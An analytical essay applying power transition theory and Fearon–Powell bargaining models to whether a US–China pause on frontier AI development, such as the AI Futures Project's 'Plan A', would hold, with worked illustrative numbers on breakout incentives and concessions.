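# Power transition theory and a US–China AI pause: does the rising power's satisfaction decide whether it lasts?

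## What the theory says and what an AI pause would freeze

Power transition theory tries to explain when the world's strongest states go to war with one another. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set it out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, and Jacek Kugler and other scholars have developed it since. Its central claim is that major war is most likely when a rising state has caught up in power with the leading state and is unhappy with the international order the leading state built. Today the leading state is the United States and the rising state is China. They are also the two countries furthest ahead in artificial intelligence, and some researchers want them to agree to slow or halt the development of more capable AI for a time. Organski wrote about war, and a pause is an agreement that two governments would have to keep in peacetime, so his theory does not automatically apply.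 But it does raise the question of what the rising state thinks of the arrangement it is joining, which people debating chips and inspectors tend to overlook.

### The hierarchy and the two conditions

Organski pictured world politics as a hierarchy. Chadwick (2002), summarising the later textbook *Power Transitions* by Ronald Tammen and colleagues, describes four ranks. The dominant power, at the top, has the largest share of power resources. The great powers below it are its potential rivals, but they also help to run the system and decide who gets what from it. Middle powers have influence in their own regions but cannot challenge the dominant power. All other states are small powers. Power here consists of population, productivity and political capacity, meaning a government's ability to control the resources inside its own country. Population changes slowly but political capacity can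 change fast, so a large, poor country may rise quickly once its government learns to use the country's existing resources.

The dominant power is the biggest state and the one that did most to set the rules on trade, money and security that other states live under. Those rules tend to suit it. The theory calls a state satisfied when it judges that this order gives it an acceptable share of the benefits and an acceptable standing, meaning the rank and rights that other states recognise.

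The main rival view is balance-of-power theory, whose best-known modern proponent is Kenneth Waltz. It holds that states fear any state that grows too strong, and they arm and form alliances to check it. Rough equality is therefore safest, because neither side can expect to win. Organski argued instead that peace is safer while the dominant power is far ahead, because no challenger can hope to beat it and it has little need to fight anyone. The danger comes as the gap closes and the challenger might win a war that would have been hopeless a generation earlier. According to an overview on the academic website E-International Relations, balance-of-power theorists also regard shifts in power as dangerous. But the scholars DiCicco and Levy, cited in a second essay on the site, hold that the two theories contradict each other on whether concentrated power makes the world more or less stable.

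Power transition theory holds that parity leads to war only when the rising state is also dissatisfied with the international order. Parity, which researchers often set at 80 per cent or more of the dominant power's capabilities, gives the rising state the means to challenge the order, and dissatisfaction gives it a reason. The usual example of a satisfied rising state is the United States, which overtook Britain around the turn of the twentieth century without a war.

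The two theories lead to different predictions about an AI pause. If equality deters, then a good time for a pause is when American and Chinese AI are level, and the pause should hold. If Organski was right, that is when China's opinion of the international order starts to matter most, and whether a pause holds depends heavily on what it would lock in.

### Plan A

A mutual pause is an agreement by both powers to stop or slow development of more capable AI for a time. It is durable if both keep to it even when leaving is possible and tempting. A breakout occurs when a power leaves the pause, openly or in secret, to gain a lead.

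The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and the group wants to delay it to 2040. The economist Li Gan (2026) gives the plan's timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock*: the United States and China reach agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

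According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial digest, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops new training runs during negotiations. Training then resumes under joint rules. Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few firms can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power demands of large data centres, and the planners expect them to find 98.5 per cent. The chips go into data centres that the other side's inspectors may audit. A ceiling on capability then rises at the same rate for both countries until it stops in the mid-2030s. To deter a breakout, the plan puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could move to seize them and the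 owner would destroy them first.

So Plan A contains two pauses, one near the start and a five-year one beginning in 2035. The several years of managed progress between them change what the later pause would freeze.

### What would stand still

A bare halt signed next year would freeze model capability where it stood that day, along with whatever lead America had. Plan A proposes a different starting point. It would require frontier companies to open their methods to everyone and let companies in several countries reach comparable capability. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explained this second principle in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan A, the two countries would be close to a tie by 2035.

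Computing power would keep growing during a pause. Under Plan A, companies continue to build data centres, and in Gan's model, installed computing power doubles every six months. But each country's share might not change. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and unless an agreement relaxed those export controls, China would end the pause with the same shortage it had at the start.

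Market share is harder to predict. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, describes American and Chinese companies as competing for the global market, with more of the gains going to China as the gap narrows. McGuire led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had become the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. If quality stopped improving, buyers would presumably give more weight to price, which might favour Chinese firms. But Plan A advises against publishing the weights of frontier models (the trained parameters, which anyone can then download and run). Several of the leading Chinese models have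 published weights, so the restriction would fall heavily on Chinese companies.

The right to set rules comes closest to what Organski meant by an order. Someone has to decide where to set the ceiling, which research counts as dangerous, and who inspects whom. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives governments no procedure for settling these questions. It quotes an episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning (AI that keeps learning on the job). Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The US president and Xi Jinping then bargain and threaten until Xi accepts a ban that binds both countries. In general, a training practice becomes illegal everywhere once a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. A member of the Plan A team replied that muddling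 through case by case would still be a large improvement on having no agreement, and invited better designs. That may be true, but weighting by bargaining power gives the most say to whoever is strongest when the dispute arises, which is the feature of an order that a rising power is most likely to resent.

### How level the two countries are

Two countries can have technical parity, meaning rough equality in AI capability, without parity in national power or computing power. The figures for the three differ a great deal.

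Organski meant parity in national power, which is usually measured by economic output. On the International Monetary Fund's figures for 2025, China's economy was a little under two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, short of the 80 per cent mark. Adjusted for price levels, it was about a third larger than America's. *Is it Actually a Deal?* lists industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity, rare earths, industrial robots and older-generation semiconductors, and others in which America leads, including AI models, commercial jets and tonnage launched into orbit. China has either reached parity in the theory's own sense or is not far from it, depending on the measure.

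The best American AI model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one as of March 2026, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). On Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Anthropic scores 1,503 points, Alibaba 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The points work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 54-point lead over Alibaba means that voters would prefer its model about 58 per cent of the time. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, puts the gap at about 3 per cent after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Those earlier figures are hard to reconcile with Stanford's 2.7 per cent in March, so Stanford and Bloomberg must be measuring different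 things. Neither percentage shows how long China would need to catch up.

Estimates in months come closer to that. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, the same lag that McGuire gives. CAISI estimated a single capability score for each of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, using a statistical method from psychological testing, and then compared release dates. On DeepSeek's own published results, the lag was only about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44 against 78 on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private. The research group Epoch AI, with data running to December 2025, found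 an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

Estimates of China's lag diverged after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The newsletter post *Kimi K3: The Open-Weights Escalation* judged that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that the model's preliminary and unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which looks more like steady progress than a leap. British and American government testers examined only its hacking skills. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company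 network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. NDTV reported a broader study by the UK's AI Security Institute that put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The narrowing may not continue. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models took effect.

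Some of the variation in these estimates is unavoidable. Companies release models every few weeks or months, as the pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so an analyst has to round the gap up, round it down or draw a smooth curve through the points. For released models, a gap of four to eight months seems the safest estimate. That would be near parity in most technologies, though perhaps not in one that moves this fast.

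China is far behind the United States in computing power. McGuire, writing before the 2026 summit in Beijing between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, estimated that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms that year. The gap in machines already in use is presumably smaller, because Chinese firms also buy American chips, rent them through the cloud and smuggle them in. McGuire is an advocate who wants to stop all three, and he believes tighter controls could extend the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. But even if the true share of new production were several times higher than he estimated, the gap would still be wide. Some of China's capacity is also hard to use. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that domestic chips often run on different software systems, and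 that developers lose time adapting their models to each.

### Why being level might not be enough

Plan A expects China to sign because it is behind. It assumes that in 2029 America has a significant lead in both models and computing power, and that China would welcome what Alexander calls "an enforced tie". That reason weakens if China closes the gap by itself. The team member who replied to *Is it Actually a Deal?* conceded this, and added that Washington would then have more reason to want a deal. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any one set of terms can satisfy both Beijing and Washington. Beijing would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

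Equality also makes a signed agreement harder to police. In Gan's worked example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, which leaves the leader far less time to discover a breakout and respond. The time shrinks even when both sides comply, because computing power keeps growing. After two years of pause, a follower that initially needed twelve months would need less than six. Each side must then spend more on monitoring to deter the other, and from about the nineteenth month the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to about thirty-two months, but Plan A's main pause is to last sixty. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, including how much each country values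 its position. Power transition theorists would want to know where those values come from, and whether they would be the same for a state that thinks the order unfair as for one content with it.

Shared worry about AI does not guarantee a lasting pause either. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reported in September 2026 that both countries were expressing concern about the technology while China continued to close the gap with the United States. Why might two states that are equally advanced in AI, and both worried about it, still fail to agree on a pause, or to keep one?

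## The view that a dissatisfied rising power will not keep a pause

Even if the United States and China agreed that AI is dangerous, they could still quarrel over who runs a pause, and power transition theorists would look for trouble there. They would expect Chinese leaders to judge the pause as part of an international order that the United States did most to build. On this view, if Chinese leaders thought that order unfair, they would keep the pause only until they had a decent chance of doing better without it. None of the theory's founding works discusses AI, so applying it to a pause takes some extrapolation. But Organski and his successors described the mechanism in enough detail to show which steps carry over.

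### How a latecomer comes to object

At first, one state is far ahead of the rest and writes the rules while no other can stop it. Kugler and Tammen write in *Regional Challenge* that it then stays on top by gathering a coalition of states that want similar rules. Rauch adds in *Beyond Peace and War* that the dominant power and its allies have more than their share of votes in international organisations, so they can often get their way by ordinary procedure. At the International Monetary Fund, for example, the biggest decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them alone. China has about 6 per cent. American controls on chip exports also depend on a coalition. They would be much weaker if the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, had not restricted their own sales in 2023.

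As other countries develop, a large one may gain power quickly. Kugler and Tammen think outside economic intervention does not change its path. By the time it nears the top, other states have already divided up the benefits. Organski called such newcomers parvenus. In a passage quoted in *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler 1981), he wrote that they "had no share in the creation of the international order", and that the states already on top seldom give up more than a little of what they enjoy. The newcomers want "a place to which they feel their increasing power entitles them". They have grown fast and expect to keep growing, so they see little reason to stay subordinate when dominance would bring them much more.

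Even some strong states conform to the existing order. Kugler and Tammen, writing in the early 2000s, put Japan and the European Union in this group, and named China, India and Russia as great powers that had perhaps not fully joined the American-led order. Challengers differ from conformers in how they judge the order. *Power Transitions* (Tammen et al., 2000) says dissatisfied states see the international system as "unfair, corrupt, biased, skewed, and dominated by hostile forces". Rauch observes that a dominant power can ignore this opinion in a small state, but not in a great power or a state that is becoming one.

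Organski and Kugler also disagree with balance-of-power theorists, who expect the stronger side to attack because it can. Organski and Kugler expect the attack to come from a weaker challenger that has almost caught up. If the same holds for agreements, the country slightly behind, which today is China, is more likely to leave an AI pause. A balance-of-power theorist would watch the leader more closely.

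The theory's founders did not think any of this made a clash certain. In a 1989 handbook chapter, Kugler and Organski described states as trying to maximise their net gains rather than power for its own sake, so a rising state could decide that the existing arrangement benefits it enough. Organski foresaw China's rise as early as 1958, but Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, point out that he was far more cautious than many later writers about predicting a war between China and the United States.

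*World Politics* and its successors treat power as something a country generates at home. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI affects every source of that power, and so may change how fast countries rise. If that is right, a pause would let outsiders influence a rising power's growth, which Organski thought they could rarely do, and a suspicious government in Beijing would have a serious reason to ask who benefits.

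It is not obvious, however, whether a pause would hurt or help China. Kugler and Tammen expected China to overtake the United States largely because it had four times as many people and because higher birth rates in Asia would keep the gap from closing. But China's population has been shrinking since 2022. AI that does people's work could make up for the missing workers, so a pause might deny China a remedy it needs. But such AI would also make computing power a substitute for population, and America has far more computing power. A Chinese strategist who accepted Organski's emphasis on population might therefore conclude that a pause protects China's remaining advantage in numbers.

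### Satisfaction as a share of the benefits

Power transition theorists usually treat a state as satisfied when it gets a large enough share of the wealth and security that the international order produces, and has enough influence over the rules that divide them up. Rauch complains, fairly, that they seldom say exactly what these benefits are.

For China, the benefits of an AI pause would include access to advanced chips, knowledge of US methods, a chance to sell existing models around the world, and some control over where the limit on AI capabilities is set. A Chinese government that cared mainly about these benefits would stay in the pause for as long as they were worth more than what it might gain by racing.

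On this account, the United States should be able to reduce China's dissatisfaction with the terms by relaxing export controls or sharing more research. But a share that seemed generous when China was eight months behind would seem too small once it had caught up, because China could then get more by leaving. A pause with fixed terms would therefore become less and less acceptable to a country that kept growing, even if nobody cheated. Regular renegotiation would help, though every new round would also give both sides an occasion to walk out.

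### Satisfaction as standing

Other scholars think leaders care about rank for its own sake, and that a rich, secure state can still be deeply dissatisfied with its rank. Murray (2019), speaking at the Carnegie Council about her book *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations*, called power transitions "principally a social phenomenon, not a material phenomenon". She pointed to America's peaceful rise past Britain as evidence that a shift in power is not enough to cause a war.

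Murray argues that recognition made the difference. A state is a great power only if the established powers treat it as one, so rising states look for visible proofs of rank, such as a battle fleet or a sphere of influence. Britain came to accept the American fleet as the natural possession of a great power. It regarded the German fleet as a threat, and German leaders took this as a refusal of the equality they were owed and went on building. Britain's reaction to similar ships therefore depended on whether it already accepted the state that built them as a great power. Geography probably explains a good deal of the difference too, since Germany was much closer to Britain than America was, and a fleet in the North Sea would be alarming whatever Britain thought of its owner. But geography does not explain why German leaders kept paying for a fleet that was making them less safe.

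Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, who adapted a psychological theory about social groups to the study of China and Russia, describe three ways for a state to raise its standing. Social mobility means imitating the leading states and seeking admission to their clubs. Social competition means trying to beat them at what they do best. Social creativity means finding another field in which to excel and persuading others that it matters. The choice depends mostly on whether the clubs are open to newcomers. If they are, imitation is worthwhile. If they are closed, the state will compete when it thinks the ranking is illegitimate or likely to change, and turn to creativity when the ranking looks fixed.

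A pause would close some of these routes. Frontier AI is where America's lead is most visible, so building better models than the Americans is an obvious way for China to compete, and a ceiling on capability would prevent that. Chinese companies have also become known for publishing the weights of strong, cheap models, which looks like social creativity. Plan A's advice against publishing frontier weights would restrict that too. That leaves social mobility, meaning admission as a full member to whatever body runs the pause, which depends on Washington. If Larson and Shevchenko are right, a pause that blocked the other two routes and offered China only junior membership would risk breaking down.

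Steven Ward's *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017) explains how a rising state might come to want to overturn an international order rather than gain a larger share within it. He argues that this happens when people in the state come to believe that the top ranks are closed to them whatever they do. Moderate politicians can then no longer promise that good behaviour will bring respect, and their opponents win the argument at home. His most striking case is Japan, which was still largely co-operating with Western governments when they refused to put a racial equality clause in the League of Nations Covenant in 1919 and when the United States barred Japanese immigrants in 1924. Hardliners later used such insults, along with the smaller naval ratio that Japan had accepted, to discredit the whole policy of co-operation.

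A government that wants more benefits would strain a pause differently from one that wants more respect. The government seeking benefits has a strong reason to cheat secretly, since it gains most if the other side keeps its promises. Secret cheating does little for a government that resents being treated as second-rate. It might prefer to leave publicly, perhaps after an inspection that went badly or a new American sanction. Good verification would catch secret cheating, but it might provoke a government that wants respect. Compensating such a government is also less reliable. It could see extra chips as a bribe to accept a lower rank, but it could value a shared chairmanship highly, even though that is easy to grant.

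These are inferences about an agreement that does not exist, and real governments want both material gains and standing. The material account better explains why a state would reopen the terms as it grew, while the standing account better explains why it might reject terms that would leave it materially better off.

### Why parity raises the stakes

A dissatisfied state is harmless if it lacks the power to act on its dissatisfaction. The table combines the theory's two conditions, power and dissatisfaction, and applies them to a pause.

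| | China far behind the United States | China at or near parity |
|---|---|---|
| China satisfied with the order | China keeps the pause. It has little reason to leave and little prospect of gaining by it. | China could leave but sees little to gain, so the pause has its best chance of lasting between equals. |
| China dissatisfied with the order | China complains and mostly complies, while it waits to grow stronger. | China has both a reason to leave and the means, so the pause is most likely to break. |

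Some invented numbers show why a dissatisfied China near parity differs so much from the other cases. Suppose a successful breakout would be worth 2 points to a satisfied China and 10 to a dissatisfied one, which would value the chance to rewrite the rules. Suppose also that China would lose 3 points from sanctions and a renewed race if it left the pause, whether or not the breakout succeeded. When China is far behind, a breakout might have a one in ten chance of success. The expected gain is then 0.2 points for a satisfied China and 1 for a dissatisfied one, so neither benefits from leaving. Near parity, with a one in two chance, the expected gains rise to 1 and 5, so only a dissatisfied China does better by leaving. Dissatisfaction adds 4 points to the expected gain near parity, compared with 0.8 when China is far behind.

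The table uses Organski's sense of parity, which is parity in national power. Technical parity shortens the distance a breakout has to cover, and in Gan's model the distance shortens further if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. National power matters more after a breakout, when the country that broke the agreement must withstand sanctions and military threats. China is already at or near parity in national power on some measures, and Plan A would bring it close to technical parity by 2035. The plan would therefore deliberately move both countries into the table's right-hand column just before its longest pause begins. This is sensible if China is satisfied by then, but a dissatisfied China would already have a motive to break the pause, and the plan would have made it more able to do so.

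Breaking a pause is also much less risky than starting a war. Organski needed a motive strong enough to make leaders risk their country's destruction, and few grievances are that strong. A government might well cheat on a limit on training runs over a grievance it would never go to war over. So if dissatisfaction matters at all, it should lead to broken agreements sooner than to wars. But a small violation also brings a smaller reward than victory in a world war, unless the violator believes, as many people in both capitals appear to, that AI will decide who leads the world.

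### Why equal limits can feel unequal

A pause that set the same capability ceiling, training limits and number of inspectors for both countries would still put China at a large disadvantage unless it also changed the supply of chips. Once both sides have models of equal quality, they can still compete on how many copies they run. That depends on computing power, where America is far ahead. China would therefore be giving up a race in which it has been slowly catching up for one in which it starts far behind.

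Someone would also have to measure compliance with the ceiling. CAISI's private tests already put Chinese models further behind than the developers' own results do. If inspectors checked compliance with American tests, under an agreement drafted mostly by Americans, Chinese officials could accept every number in the text and still feel that the United States was judging them by its own standards. They could also resent the ban on continual learning in the Plan A scenario, since only the United States wanted it, even though it binds both countries equally.

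A pause may also set back the faster-growing country more, since each month of delay is a month in which it would have gained on its rival. But in *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler found that countries defeated in major wars recovered in less than two decades and ended up about where they would have been without the war, a pattern they named the phoenix factor. If even a lost world war hardly changes a country's long-run position, five years without better AI should not either, and a rising power that trusts its own growth can wait. AI may be an exception, because a lead in AI research might help the leader pull further ahead. But nobody gains such a lead during a pause that works, so waiting seems reasonable for as long as Beijing believes that Washington is complying.

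Equal limits can please a rising power more than their material effect would warrant. Under Plan A, the United States would negotiate an "enforced tie" with one other country and let that country's inspectors into its data centres. A government that wants the world to see it as America's equal would value this highly, even if the deal left it at a slight disadvantage in chips and market share.

Organski's account of the latecomer offers a further reason for hope. Latecomers resent rules that others wrote before they arrived, but superintelligence has no established order yet, and China is strong enough to help write one. If China were a genuine co-author, it would not be a latecomer to that order. However, the alliances, sanctions and export controls of the older order would still be in place, and it is doubtful that Chinese leaders could feel like founders of an AI agreement while remaining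 the targets of chip controls that came before it.

### Whether anyone can see dissatisfaction coming

Critics have long suspected that scholars judge a rising state's satisfaction only after the event, calling it dissatisfied if it started a war and content if it kept the peace. An explanation of that kind fits any outcome, so it cannot predict anything. Rauch, who is sympathetic to the theory, admits that its supporters have been "rather unsuccessful" in defining and measuring satisfaction convincingly.

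Rauch thinks part of the confusion comes from using one word for both what a state dislikes about the order and how hard it is prepared to push for change. He limits satisfaction to the first and calls the second will to power. He breaks will to power down into how active the state is abroad, whether it has a specific order of its own in mind, and whether it accepts force as a means. If a rising state is dissatisfied but lacks the will to act, Rauch calls the power transition "missed". If it is satisfied and has no wish to lead, he calls the transition "eschewed".

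America overtook Britain long before it took much part in running European affairs. Rauch therefore argues that its rise in the nineteenth century, usually treated as power transition theory's main example of a peaceful transition, was a missed or eschewed one, and that leadership passed peacefully only later. American restraint may have reflected a lack of interest as much as approval of the British order. This distinction suggests that a China with many complaints might still comply with an AI pause for years if its leaders had other priorities. But Rauch warns that a missed transition can turn into a dangerous one when the rising power develops the will to lead.

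Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that dominant powers find it hard to identify a future challenger, partly because a rising state may deliberately accommodate the stronger one to avoid making an enemy too early. If so, five years of perfect compliance by a weaker China would be little evidence of how it would act once it reached parity with the United States. This weakens the hope that an early, modest agreement will build trust. It also raises a problem for the theory, because if hostile acts prove dissatisfaction and friendly acts may conceal it, no behaviour could count as evidence of satisfaction.

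Measuring dissatisfaction requires evidence that does not depend on whether the state later fought or cheated. Scholars have tried United Nations votes and alliance patterns, among other measures. Chan, a political scientist who has criticised the theory for two decades, describes the resulting research as large and usually quantitative. Some researchers have also used military build-ups, but these seem a poor measure because a state that accepts the rules may still arm out of fear. For a pause, specific complaints would be more informative. If Chinese negotiators objected to how an inspection body made decisions, and dropped the objection after a reform, that would suggest a real and limited grievance. If each concession brought a new and larger demand, the grievance would probably be about rank or American leadership itself. Arguments inside China would also be useful evidence, since Ward's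 mechanism works through domestic politics and should be visible there before any agreement collapses.

So circularity is a stronger objection to loose uses of the theory than to the theory itself. Anyone who predicts that China will break a pause because it is dissatisfied needs a way to tell beforehand whether it is dissatisfied. The prediction could also help make itself true. Rauch points out that if American officials assume every rising power is hostile, they will try to contain it, and containment is likely to create the dissatisfaction they feared.

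### When the dominant power is the unhappy one

Power transition theorists have usually treated the dominant power as satisfied by definition, because it made the international order and presides over it. Rauch replies that orders change, and so do the interests of the people who run a country. International organisations develop their own ways of working, and a new government may dislike what an earlier one built. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until it stopped working in 2019, and has left the Paris climate agreement twice. An essay on E-International Relations also points to the slogan "Make America great again", which suggests discontent with the country's place in the world.

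Rauch's typology applies the same variables to the dominant power as to the rising one. He assumes a rising power with both the strength and the will to lead, then varies whether each country is satisfied and whether the dominant power still has the will to defend its position, which gives eight combinations. In the four where the dominant power has lost the will, Rauch expects peace even if the rising power is dissatisfied, because nobody opposes it. In the two where a dissatisfied rising power meets a dominant power determined to keep its position, he expects a high risk of war. In the last two, the dominant power is just as determined but the rising power is satisfied, as the traditional theory requires for peace, yet Rauch calls the outcome uncertain. The two countries may end up leading together if the dominant power is also satisfied, but this is less likely if it is dissatisfied.

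Satisfying China might therefore not be enough to make a pause last. The United States shows no sign of having lost the will to lead in AI. Under Plan A it would give up its advantage in models and accept a tie, and a later president could easily see that as a humiliating deal that should never have been made. American companies would be near parity with Chinese ones but have more computing power, and so a better chance of a successful breakout. The argument that a dissatisfied state with means and motive will not keep a pause would then apply to the United States.

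Chan and several co-authors have pressed this point furthest, objecting that scholars almost automatically call rising states revisionist, meaning intent on changing the order, when the dominant power is the state most able to change it. In a 2019 article, Chan, Weixing Hu and Kai He compared how far China and the United States had followed widely accepted international norms, and concluded that China had become less revisionist over time and the United States more so. *Contesting Revisionism* (2021), a later book by Chan and co-authors, distinguishes revision by force from revision through institutions, which a state of any rank can attempt, for example by founding new organisations or obstructing old ones.

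Their comparison depends on what "the order" means. If it means the rules of the United Nations, a state that breaks them is revisionist whatever its rank. Organski and Kugler meant an order that serves the dominant power. That power can occasionally break its own rules and still like the order, because it expects others to tolerate the exceptions. Ignoring an inconvenient resolution may therefore only be privilege, though obstructing the trade court looks like real discontent. This distinction doesn't much reassure the other party to an agreement, since a state that exempts itself from the rules is as hard to rely on as one that wants to abolish them.

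Rauch mentions another source of discontent in a footnote, and it may be the most relevant to AI. A dominant power can be satisfied with the present order and still fear the one it expects its successor to build. An American government in that position might have no objection to a pause when it signed, but it would leave once it became convinced that China would write the rules that came after.

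## The view that bargaining terms and credible promises decide

An American government that feared the rules China might write after a pause would be hard to reassure, because China could not credibly promise what those rules would be. Many political scientists think such problems, more than a state's satisfaction with the international order, explain wars between rational governments. If they are right, a pause lasts when each side gets at least as much from its terms as it could get by leaving, and trusts that this will still be true in a few years.

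### Why a deal almost always exists

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the division of territory or influence it would end in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Each would get $30 on average from war, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

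The same reasoning applies to unequal states. If a state would win a war with probability p and the war would cost it c, it does better by accepting any share larger than p − c than by fighting. Its opponent will concede anything up to p plus its own cost of fighting. Fearon calls the space between these two limits the bargaining range. The range shifts as p changes, but it exists as long as war is costly, leaders do not seek risk, and the two sides can divide what they are fighting over.

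So on this view, neither parity nor a large imbalance is especially dangerous. Robert Powell's 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power* developed this point, arguing that the risk of war is lowest when the division of benefits matches the division of power, however power is divided. His 2006 paper *War as a Commitment Problem* defines a dissatisfied state as one that prefers fighting to the status quo. Powell treats the cost of war as a fraction of the prize, but with Fearon's simpler subtraction, a state is dissatisfied when its chance of winning, p, minus its cost of war, c, is greater than its present share, q. A state with an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.10 can expect 0.40 from fighting, so it is dissatisfied with a share of 0.30 and satisfied with 0.45, even if it complains about the order.

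Powell defines satisfaction as how well a state's benefits match its power. Dissatisfaction therefore depends on power, and Organski's two conditions for war are no longer separate. A rising state whose share of the benefits stays the same will become dissatisfied as it grows, and a larger share will make it satisfied again, so there is no separate grievance to investigate.

### The terms of a pause

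With a few changes, the reasoning also fits a pause. The adaptation here is only an illustration with invented numbers, and neither Fearon nor Powell proposed it.

Let everything that the United States and China could gain from advanced AI, in money and influence, add up to 1. China's share under the pause is q. Its expected share if it left and both countries raced is now p. A breakout would cost China k, which includes the risk that inspectors detect it and other countries punish it. Racing would also expose China to a danger that the pause avoids, which costs it d. China stays in the pause if

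q ≥ p − k − d.

Suppose the pause gives China 0.30 and a race would give it 0.50, minus 0.05 for the breakout and 0.10 for the danger. Leaving is then worth 0.35, which is more than 0.30, so China leaves. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

| Terms | q | p | k | d | Value of leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting terms | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | China leaves |
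| China gets a larger share | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | China stays |
| Racing looks more dangerous | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.29 | China stays |
| China expects less from a race | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 | China stays |
| A larger share also strengthens China | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | China leaves |

The United States could easily accept the larger Chinese share. If a race would harm both countries equally, racing is worth 0.35 to the United States too, so it would agree to a Chinese share of up to 0.65. Any Chinese share between 0.35 and 0.65 is better for both countries than racing, and the starting terms fail only because they lie just outside that range.

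The last row of the table shows a more troubling case. Some concessions, such as a vote on where to set the capability ceiling, are useful only inside the pause. Others, such as advanced chips, would also help China in a race. In the table, a concession worth 0.06 raises China's prospects in a race by 0.05, which cancels nearly all of its effect. If the United States made five such concessions, China's share would be 0.60 and leaving would also be worth 0.60, so China would stay. But China could by then expect 0.75 from a race, and the most the United States would concede to avoid one would have risen to 0.90. Nothing would stop China from asking for more. An American negotiator who foresaw this might refuse the first concession, even though both countries would like the pause with China at 0.36 if China could promise to stop there.

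Fearon describes the same trap with territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the refusal led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. In a formal version of the argument, he found that war breaks out only if the smallest possible concession changes the military balance abruptly. If power can shift in small steps, the weaker side concedes gradually instead of fighting. Powell adds that the abrupt shift must be fairly large compared with the losses from war.

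Governments can make some AI concessions in instalments and others only all at once. The US could send China a hundred thousand chips in monthly shipments and stop if China broke the agreement, but it could not take back a frontier model's weights or training method once China had them. If this theory is right, a pause can survive the handover of chips much more easily than the handover of weights or training methods.

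### Promises about the future

A commitment problem arises when a state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its power if it grows stronger. Fearon uses it to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. He thinks the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack, as the usual explanation holds. In 1914, German leaders worried about how Russia would use its growing army in the Balkans. Russia might sincerely have offered restraint, but nobody could have enforced the offer after the balance of power had changed. Fearon does not think this problem caused the First World War by itself, though it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

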